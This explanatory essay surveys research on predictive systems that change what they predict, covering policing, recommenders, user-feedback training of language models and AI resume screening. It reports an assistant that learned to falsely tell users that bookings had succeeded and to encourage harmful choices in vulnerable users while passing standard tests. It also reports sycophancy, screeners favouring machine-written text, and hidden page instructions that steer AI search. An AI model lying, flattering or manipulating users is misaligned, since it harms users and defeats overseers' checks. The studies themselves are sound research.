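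The correction works because the department knows how many patrols it sent, but it usually does not know whether officers search people more readily in one district or whether residents there are less willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues assume that police learn of crimes at the same rate everywhere, and concede that the correction might fail otherwise. If the two districts have equal crime but officers in A notice twice as much of it as officers in B, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime in A.

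Evidence from police departments that used such software is thin. The Markup (2021) reported that few independent reviews existed because the companies had not released their raw data. It also pointed out that Lum and Isaac had not used any forecasts that police received. A newspaper article by one of the Oakland researchers, republished by the AI Incident Database, summarizes three studies of software in use. One, which PredPol's founders helped write, found a small fall in property crime. The research organization RAND found no fall in crime with a similar tool in Shreveport, Louisiana, and another study found no evidence that Chicago's list of suspicious people had reduced murders. These studies measured crime, but to detect a feedback loop, researchers would need to follow the forecasts over time and compare them with data that does not depend on where officers went, such as a survey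 of victims.

### Models in public services

Outside policing, too, researchers have described more feedback loops than they have measured. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real data, but modelled people's response instead of observing it. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by how much the developer knows about D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A developer who can simulate the response well can test many models without affecting anyone. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate the response from data, and errors in the estimate carry over to the model.

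Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help, hoping to make those predictions wrong. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and other researchers found that Wisconsin's system accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. After years of use, the system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

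In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of applied work for governments and public services. They describe a Mexican social-services system that changes the circumstances of households it will later assess, and a clinical system that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care. Staff contact the patients at risk, and the results become training data for the next model. Following MacKenzie, De Unánue and Sobrino distinguish models that change behaviour from models that make the world resemble themselves, and they claim only that systems in use do at least the first. Their two examples support that claim, but showing that a system had made the world resemble its predictions would require comparing the people it affected with similar people it did not.

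De Unánue and Sobrino would judge a model by its effects, compared with what the organization was doing before. One team assessed a system for reducing pretrial detention against the rule that court services already used to set priorities, and found that the system was fairer and that fewer people were held under it. Such a comparison requires an organization to write down its existing practice, and De Unánue and Sobrino say many resist this because the result is often embarrassing.

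## Recommender systems and assistants that change their users

A recommender system picks the posts, videos or products that each person sees, and companies often train it to get as many clicks as possible. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such a system can get more clicks by changing "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He thought this was already happening on social media and was pushing people towards political extremes, because people with extreme views are easier to predict.

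In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader quotes Russell's passage and accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but doubts that existing ones do. The reader argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

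Suppose a news site shows a man one story per visit, and he clicks only if it is on the subject he feels like reading about. If he wants politics on half his visits and sport on the other half, and the site can't tell which, it gets a click half the time. If he comes to want politics on 90 per cent of his visits, the site can get a click that often by always showing him politics. It would gain just as much if he came to want sport that often, so the incentive to make him predictable does not by itself favour extreme views. Russell's argument that it does depends on his separate claim that extremists are more predictable than other people.

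A rise in clicks can also have other causes. The site may have learned that the man prefers politics, or it may have changed what he clicks without changing what he wants, for instance by writing misleading headlines that he regrets clicking. The click log would look much the same in all these cases. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that platforms have largely stopped relying on people's own ratings, because ratings predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does. A rating, like a click, is only a report of what someone wants, but ratings could at least have shown that people were clicking on things they disliked.

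### How a learner can make its own task easier

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm will take advantage of its influence on people. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions, but they were concerned with changes that make a task easier in a way the designer did not intend.

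Their simplest test involves no users at all. At each step a program guesses two random numbers, both centred on 0, and its error is the sum of the squared differences between guesses and numbers. The intended solution is to guess 0 for both. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, the average error per step is

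- 1 + 1 = 2 for a program that always guesses 0 and 0;
- 0 + (1 + 0.5²) = 1.25 for one that always guesses 0 and just over 0.5, once the first step is past.

Ordinary training did not lead to the second strategy because it adjusts each guess to reduce the error at the current step. Guessing 0.5 increases that error, and the adjustment does not account for the benefit one step later.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly overwrite the worst fifth. A copy that happened to guess above 0.5 had smaller errors afterwards, so it was more likely to be kept and copied. Programs now often learned to change their own inputs, especially when the population was large and selection frequent. The measure of error was the same as before, so an engineer could produce this behaviour by changing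 only the training method.

In another test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its immediate reward by half a point but lowered its next reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Yet with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, even without population-based training. The program usually repeated its last action, so it mostly recorded scores of 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting, which made cooperation look like the better immediate choice.

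The remedy they tried, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program sacrifices reward, the benefit now goes to whichever program comes next, so selection no longer favours programs that do this. In most versions of both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

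Context swapping failed in a simulated news service where showing people an article always increased their interest in its subject, and people who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

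Krueger and colleagues built both kinds of change into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are in real life. It does show that a service's users can become easier to predict without anyone changing their mind, if the less predictable ones leave.

### Simulated users whose tastes moved

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated something closer to Russell's claim. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and made people's choices less random in some parts of the circle than in others. The chance that a user picks an item is proportional to

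e^(β × m),

where m measures how well the item matches the user's taste and β how consistently the user chooses. If two items are equally common and their values of m differ by 1, a user with β = 1 picks the better match 73 per cent of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98 per cent of the time. A recommender can get more engagement from the more consistent user. The simulated users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the service to satisfy.

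One recommender maximized engagement at the next step only. Another used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to maximize engagement over a longer period. A third did the same but also got credit for items that users would have liked with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed on a random feed. Averaged over 1,000 simulated users, the recommenders scored as follows:

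| Recommender | Judged by users' current tastes | By their original tastes | By tastes developed on a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best in the first column, which is the only one that resembles an ordinary engagement figure. Its users were happy with items they would have had no use for at the start. The extra credit prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a drop that a company would certainly notice.

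A real platform can't fill in the last two columns directly, because it has no record of tastes that people have lost or never developed. Carroll and colleagues estimated those columns with a model trained on past choices. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too high for the long-term one, totalling 8.91 across the three columns when the true total was 6.33. The simulated people were also far simpler than real ones, which made the estimation easier. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which changing tastes would benefit the recommender, so the experiment shows what could happen if Russell is right about people but doesn't test whether he is.

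### When the changed user approves

The table doesn't settle which column should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's makers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. It eases her worries about her health, and she goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request, but if asked now, she will say that the assistant has served her well.

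Their standard example has numbers. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him some scores −100 by his present preferences. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further dose scores +100 by his new ones. Over H rounds, an assistant that always shows him conspiracy theories scores

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob pays as soon as there are three rounds.

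Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a designer might set instead, and find a flaw in each:

| What the AI maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the person's preferences at each moment | Converting Bob pays from three rounds on |
| Satisfaction by final preferences | Converting Bob pays even in a single round |
| Satisfaction by initial preferences | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
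| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
| Satisfaction at the next moment only | Clickbait pays, because the loss of trust comes later |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
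| Outcomes at least as good as doing nothing, by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

One response is to hold the AI to what the person wanted before it had any influence. That standard is independent of the AI, but it does not settle what is good for the person. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows his original wish encourages him to become a poet and to continue even after he comes to hate the life.

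People also sometimes want their tastes to change, as when someone asks a music service to teach them to enjoy opera. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes that systems learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which preferences to have. This would distinguish the person who wants to enjoy opera from Bob, if someone asked them both beforehand. It would help less with Alice, who had clearly stated a meta-preference and later dropped that too.

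Bob's scores are not enough to determine whether the AI's influence on him is desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but every number stays the same. If the AI had introduced Bob to exercise, which he hated at first and then loved, most people would probably call that a success, based on a view about exercise that isn't in his scores.

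### Assistants trained on a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on approval from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that had earned a thumbs-up and less likely to give those that had earned a thumbs-down.

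In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through. This changed only what users reported, since they still wanted a ticket. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. When users raised political subjects, it learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

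Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their therapy experiment with only a few users who would. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation, such as signs that a person was gullible or depended on the chatbot. It still targeted the vulnerable users when no user was described as gullible.

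Standard evaluations mostly missed this. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on published tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as before training.

The harm is hard to detect partly because it is rare. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 of the assistant's conversations would include none of them about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). An inspector could reduce that risk by reading more conversations, but a larger general test would not help if none of its questions came from the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend examining conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

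Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lying, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough.

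Williams and colleagues acknowledge that all the users were simulated and that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They found the same tendency in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards. Their argument depends on a few real people rewarding harmful answers, which is easy to believe.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a commercial assistant the next year. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release, after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well on the company's usual tests, and people in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something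 was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

Later in 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported experiments in which 1,604 people received advice about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering answers from an AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more. This is a small, real version of Alice's case, because the people whose attitudes had shifted were also the most likely to give a thumbs-up. The experiments measured intentions soon after the advice, so they do not show whether it ended any friendships. Neither the experiments nor the GPT-4o episode shows how much the newer models of 2026 flatter people.

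### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics to run the largest early experiments on real feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that moved some users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. It lasted three months and included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

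People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Other experiments in the same project reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that these did not change attitudes either. Garcia (2023) concludes in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that adjusting feeds has limited power to make people less polarized.

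That is a fair conclusion about adjusting feeds, but it doesn't cover the effects the feeds had already had. Most of these people had used algorithmic feeds for years. If a feed had changed their views before 2020, three months without it might not have changed them back. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* also points out this limitation. Meta had also temporarily changed its ranking around the election to show less misinformation, so the algorithmic feed may have been milder than usual.

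An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, tested switching between algorithmic and chronological feeds in both directions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023 and surveyed them before and after, without the company's help.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and moved some of their opinions to the right. People who made this switch became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported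 or on hostility between the parties.

The accounts people followed may explain why the effect occurred in only one direction. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and its users became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later switches to a chronological feed still follows those accounts and sees their posts. This could also help explain the Meta results, though the platforms, years and people were different. X users who had already chosen a chronological feed may also have reacted differently from those who had kept the algorithm.

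Engagement figures alone would have made the algorithmic feed on X look like an improvement. Surveys conducted independently of the feed detected the change in opinion seven years after Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking. They can't show why the algorithm favoured certain posts. It may have learned that those posts got more clicks, or the company may have chosen to promote them.

A feed can also affect its users within days. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Increasing or reducing the hostile partisan content they saw changed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, and the experiment does not show how long it lasted.

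### Whether anyone became more predictable

None of these field experiments measured predictability. A person whose opinions on immigration have moved to the right may become easier or harder to predict, depending on how mixed those opinions were to begin with.

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used 51 million public Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to measure how much effort it took for users to signal that their taste had changed. He called this the "Barrier-to-Exit". If a woman goes from rating thrillers unusually highly to rating them unusually low, the barrier is higher the more ratings she gives in between and the higher those ratings are. After adjusting for how active users were, he found that the barrier rose over the twenty years.

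The trend is compatible with Russell's claim but is weak evidence for it. Rystrøm had ratings but no record of what Amazon had recommended, and no comparison group that bought books without recommendations. His analysis covered only 50,626 of about 15 million users, because the measure is defined only for people who rate many books and whose ratings change in this way. It therefore leaves out people whose ratings never changed in this way, the users Amazon could predict most easily. Rystrøm warns that the sample may be biased and that the measure may not capture what it is meant to.

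By contrast, Rystrøm reports that a 2014 study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, by Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time, but narrowed less for people who followed the site's recommendations.

So none of these studies shows a deployed system making its users more predictable. To test for this, a platform could randomly assign new users to different feeds and, some months later, offer everyone the same choice of items. Researchers would then predict those choices using the same method and the same amount of past data for each person. If their predictions were more accurate for one feed's users, that feed had probably made them more predictable. The researchers would also have to include people who had left the platform, because otherwise a feed that drove away its least predictable users would appear to have changed the rest.

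## Writing and applying for jobs to suit a language model

Job applicants try to look like what the employer wants. Many now ask a language model to write or polish their applications, and some employers use one to screen them. If both sides use the same model, applications could come to match the screening criteria closely without anybody getting better at the job.

### When it pays to change

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school chose its pupils by counting books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant sees the rule and can change what Jury will see, but at a loss. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant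 makes a change only if the loss is less than 2. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat such gaming as one kind of performative prediction and as a case of Goodhart's law.

Suppose an employer scores résumés out of 100, and applicants whose unpolished résumés would score 60 or more can do the job. An interview is worth £500 to an applicant, and each extra point costs £50 in time and help, so nobody will pay for more than 10 points.

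- If the pass mark is 60, an applicant who starts at 52 pays £400 for 8 points and gets an interview. So can almost anyone above 50, and the employer sees many people who can't do the job.
- If the pass mark is 70, the same applicant would have to spend £900, so she gives up. An applicant who starts at 62 pays £400 and gets in.
- If a language model cuts the cost to £5 a point, an applicant who starts at 10 can reach 70 for £300. Even a pass mark of 100 would keep almost nobody out.

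*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves a general version of the second case. An employer can restore the decisions it wanted by raising the pass mark by the most that an applicant could profitably gain. But the applicant who started at 62 was already good enough and now has to spend £400 to pass. Her loss resembles that of the households that bricked up windows, and the employer's records don't show it. The remedy also works only if everyone faces the same costs. An applicant who pays only £25 a point can get from 51 to 70.

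Hardt and colleagues show that when costs have a fairly simple form, an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. Hardt and colleagues doubt that employers or schools can solve the problem by keeping the rule secret, since people can often work it out from who gets accepted.

### Improvement, gaming and better description

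The game scores Jury's decision against what Contestant was like before making any changes, so it assumes that no change makes Contestant better qualified. That assumption fits someone who buys books and never reads them, but not someone who takes a training course. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. Learning to program affects an applicant's work, unlike adding the phrase "results-driven" to her application.

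Real improvement usually costs more than manipulation. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that when improvement costs enough, everyone who acts chooses manipulation. Suppose the applicant scoring 52 could take a £300 course that would truly bring her up to 60. If rewriting her résumé costs £400, she takes the course. If a language model can rewrite it for £40, she skips the course. Cheap rewriting can therefore discourage training even if the employer's rule stays the same.

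A rewrite can also make a résumé more accurate. A good engineer who writes poor English might score 52 when her skills warrant 65, and a model that describes those skills clearly is correcting an error. The employer sees only a higher score, which it would also see if she had taken the course or padded her résumé.

### Models that prefer machine-written résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. The same model then saw only the original and new summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger. Xu and colleagues told the models to write summaries of ordinary length, because models judging text tend to favour longer answers.

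Bias here is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the person's. Eight of the nine models favoured their own. After statistical adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features, five of the larger models had a bias of between 67 and 82 per cent. A model with a bias of 82 per cent picks its own summary in 91 pairs out of 100 and the person's in the other 9.

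The models' summaries may have been better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this objection to earlier tests of self-preference, since a model that writes better than its rival ought to prefer its own work. Counting long words and pronouns is a crude way to adjust for quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the pairs. They found that the models kept choosing their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human one. That is better evidence of bias, though each comparison had only three judges, with 30 pairs apiece.

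The evidence that models prefer *their own* writing to that of other models is much weaker. GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, preferred the summaries of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, with a bias of 12 per cent against GPT-4o and 15.5 per cent against Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B after adjustment. With human judgments as the measure of quality, none of the three showed a statistically clear preference for its own summaries over another model's. The study mainly found a preference for machine-written summaries over human ones, so an applicant may gain more from using a leading model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

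Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of each of five people's résumés, one with the person's own summary and one with the screening model's. The model shortlisted four of the ten, so without bias it would choose two of each kind on average. Résumés with the model's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60 per cent is a relative increase, these résumés took about 2.5 of the four places. Elsewhere in the paper, "more likely" refers to gaps in percentage points, and on that reading the split would be more lopsided.

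In these pools, half of the ten résumés had machine-written summaries. If all ten did, each applicant would be back to a 40 per cent chance. Everyone would have a reason to use the model, but compared with before it existed, they would gain only the time saved on writing.

Two remedies reduced the bias. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other added two small models with little self-preference and took a majority vote. Converted into the share of equally good pairs in which the machine-written summary wins, the results are roughly these:

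| Screening model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 81% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 90% | 65% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 80% | 65% |

An unbiased screener would score 50 per cent, but so would one that chose applicants at random. Two weak models can outvote the strong one, and the figures do not measure whether the panel still picks good applicants. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may differ in the models employers use in 2026.

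Chen and Xiao tested a related weakness in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (September 2026). They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways, for example as bullet points or as AI-polished prose. Six small models scored the résumés. The most accurate model ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78 per cent of pairs, but changing the presentation altered 30 per cent of its decisions. For the other models, it altered between 29 and 46 per cent.

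Some of those changes are harmless, because about a fifth of the pairs were of equally qualified candidates and breaking a tie between them counts as a change. But even if the most accurate model changed its decision on every such pair, it must also have changed about 12 per cent of its decisions between candidates whose qualifications differed. The study did not test whether a model favours its own prose, so it doesn't replicate the work of Xu and colleagues, but its results make it more believable that wording alone can decide who gets an interview.

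### What the employer would see

If applicants and the screener used the same model, the employer would probably see scores rise and bunch together. The shortlist would be full of clear and relevant applications. A manager who had the model check its own decisions would find that the second set mostly matched the first, and one who read the shortlisted applications herself might well like them too. But she would have no way of noticing the good candidates who had written their own summaries and been screened out.

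To find out whether the scores still mean anything, she needs to know how people perform once hired. Two groups of economists have studied this using data from Freelancer.com, where workers around the world bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied bids for coding jobs. They graded each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it addressed the particular job. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, writing a tailored proposal took effort, and workers who made the effort tended to do the job well. The later figures below come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, almost a year after the job site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals.

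| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point | +1.7 points | None detectable |

The time a worker spent on an application, from first opening the job post to sending the bid, predicted whether the job would end with a five-star rating almost as well in the later period as in the earlier one. Careful workers still did better work, but employers couldn't see how long they had spent and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

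Covering only people who got hired could distort these results. An employer who hired somebody despite a poor proposal probably had another reason to think well of him, and that would make proposals look less informative than they were. The distortion should have been greater before ChatGPT, when employers relied on proposals more, so it is unlikely to explain the decline.

A more awkward problem is that Galdin and Silbert used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to grade the proposals. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9, and the results of Xu and colleagues raise the possibility that this score reflects the grader's bias toward machine prose. In a small sample that Galdin and Silbert checked, however, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two readers' grades differed from each other.

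In a second study, *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) avoid the problem by measuring tailoring as the overlap in vocabulary between a proposal and the job post, using 5.8 million proposals. The site launched its tool in April 2023 for workers on certain membership plans, so they could compare workers with and without access. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and weaker writers gained the most. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer weakened by 52 per cent.

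Workers who did not use the tool also lost out. The link weakened by 36 per cent for their proposals, compared with 70 per cent for proposals written with the tool. Some of these workers may have been using ChatGPT instead, but employers seem to have become warier of well-tailored proposals in general. Employers relied more on a worker's record on the site, which is harder to fake but doesn't help newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that such visible characteristics explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability between workers.

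Whether the jobs went worse is less clear. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completion in the first months after the launch, and in Galdin and Silbert's data the completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99 per cent of the earlier rate. AI may also have made coders more productive, which could hide the effect of worse matching. To isolate that effect, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market before ChatGPT as if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often, while employers' gains hardly changed because they paid lower wages. This is an extreme case, since employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024.

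### When help with writing is useful

Easier writing saves workers time and lets a coder whose English is weak explain what she would do. Emma Wiles and colleagues ran a large field experiment on an online labour market in which some jobseekers got automated help with spelling, grammar and style. Those workers were hired more often, and employers were no less satisfied with them afterwards. If the help had only made less able workers look better, satisfaction should have dropped. But the tool corrected what people had already written, while a language model can also supply the content.

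Workers on Freelancer.com who revised the AI's draft seem to have done better than those who sent it unchanged. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent one standard deviation longer editing had a 0.29-point higher chance of an offer, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted bids. In Galdin and Silbert's data, however, proposals written with the tool got lower grades for tailoring when workers spent more time on the application. Perhaps workers were removing text that matched the job post but said little, although they may also have chosen to edit when they already had a good chance of an offer.

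An employer could separate these cases by interviewing a small random share of applicants whatever their score, hiring some of them, and having supervisors who had never seen the applications rate their work a year later. If people with high scores did better work than those the score would have screened out, the score would still be informative. If not, applicants would merely have learned to fit it. Comparing the work of hires who had the same score, but did or didn't use a model to apply, would show whether the model's help revealed ability or imitated it. The employer can't answer these questions by rating only the people who passed the screen, because it would know nothing about the work of those it rejected.

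### Speech, stories and websites

People may also pick up a model's style without trying to please one. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched transcripts of academic talks on YouTube for words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve" and "meticulous". A later version of the study added conversational podcasts. Speakers began using these words more after ChatGPT's release. Unlike the Filipino families whom Clavería ordered to take surnames from a list, they had not been told to change.

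Yakura and colleagues looked for a break from each word's earlier trend, to separate the model's influence from ordinary change in the language. This rules out an existing slow drift, but not another cause that began around the same time. Some lecturers may also have been reading from scripts written with ChatGPT's help, though this is less likely in podcast conversations.

Experiments can better separate AI's influence from ordinary change because participants get access to the AI at random. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these stories higher than stories written without help, especially when the writers were less creative, but the stories were also more alike. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions helped both Indian and American participants write faster, but they helped the Americans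 more and made the Indians write more like Americans.

Website owners have a stronger motive to write for language models, because AI search tools answer a question directly and cite only a few pages. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages in several ways and tested them on a benchmark of 10,000 queries. Adding quotations, statistics and references increased a page's visibility in the answers by up to 40 per cent. They measured visibility by how much of the answer drew on the page and how early that material appeared. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, did little or nothing.

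Some of this rewriting helps people too, since a real statistic and a reference often make a page more useful. But an invented statistic could raise visibility just as much, because the measure doesn't depend on whether a page is true. Fredrik Nestaas and colleagues (2024) showed that hidden instructions in a page could make AI search tools promote one product over its rivals. Each seller gains by adding such instructions, but when all sellers do, the answers get worse for everyone. To measure the harm, researchers would have to check answers from before and after the rewriting against facts established elsewhere.

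## Would advanced AI hide its errors by changing the world?

An employer who doubts her résumé screen can hire a few of the people it rejected and see how they do. Optimists about AI accept that every proxy is imperfect, but they expect people to handle most bad ones in roughly this way, by noticing when one fails and then repairing or replacing it. The opposing argument is that a capable enough AI system could change the evidence people would need to notice the failure.

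### When an incomplete measure does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine she has told to increase only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the machine can raise one feature only by lowering another.

Their example is a service that recommends posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value to her is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so each extra unit of a feature costs more than the last. She tells the system to maximize revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 of each of the others, then raises the first pair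 together while the second pair falls:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the total value peaks at 20 and ends lower than it started. Optimizing the proxy helps at first, but the proxy alone does not show when further optimization starts to lower the total value.

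Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at the highest value of its proxy, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible level. The person's loss has no limit if those features can fall far enough and if pushing the world a long way in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this last condition is the wrong one, because it excludes any scale of value with a bottom, and proxies can plainly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also doesn't show that people end up worse off than they were. If the service had started with 4 units each of diversity and well-being instead of 7, the total would have risen from 10 to 14.1.

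Neth proposes a different condition under which maximizing a proxy must eventually do harm. The proxy omits some feature that is above its minimum today, and letting that feature fall to its minimum would make the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. A university department that counts publications probably meets this condition, since no number of papers would make up for all of them being worthless. The condition is easier to accept than the original, but neither establishes how soon the harm would begin.

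### What updating the measure requires
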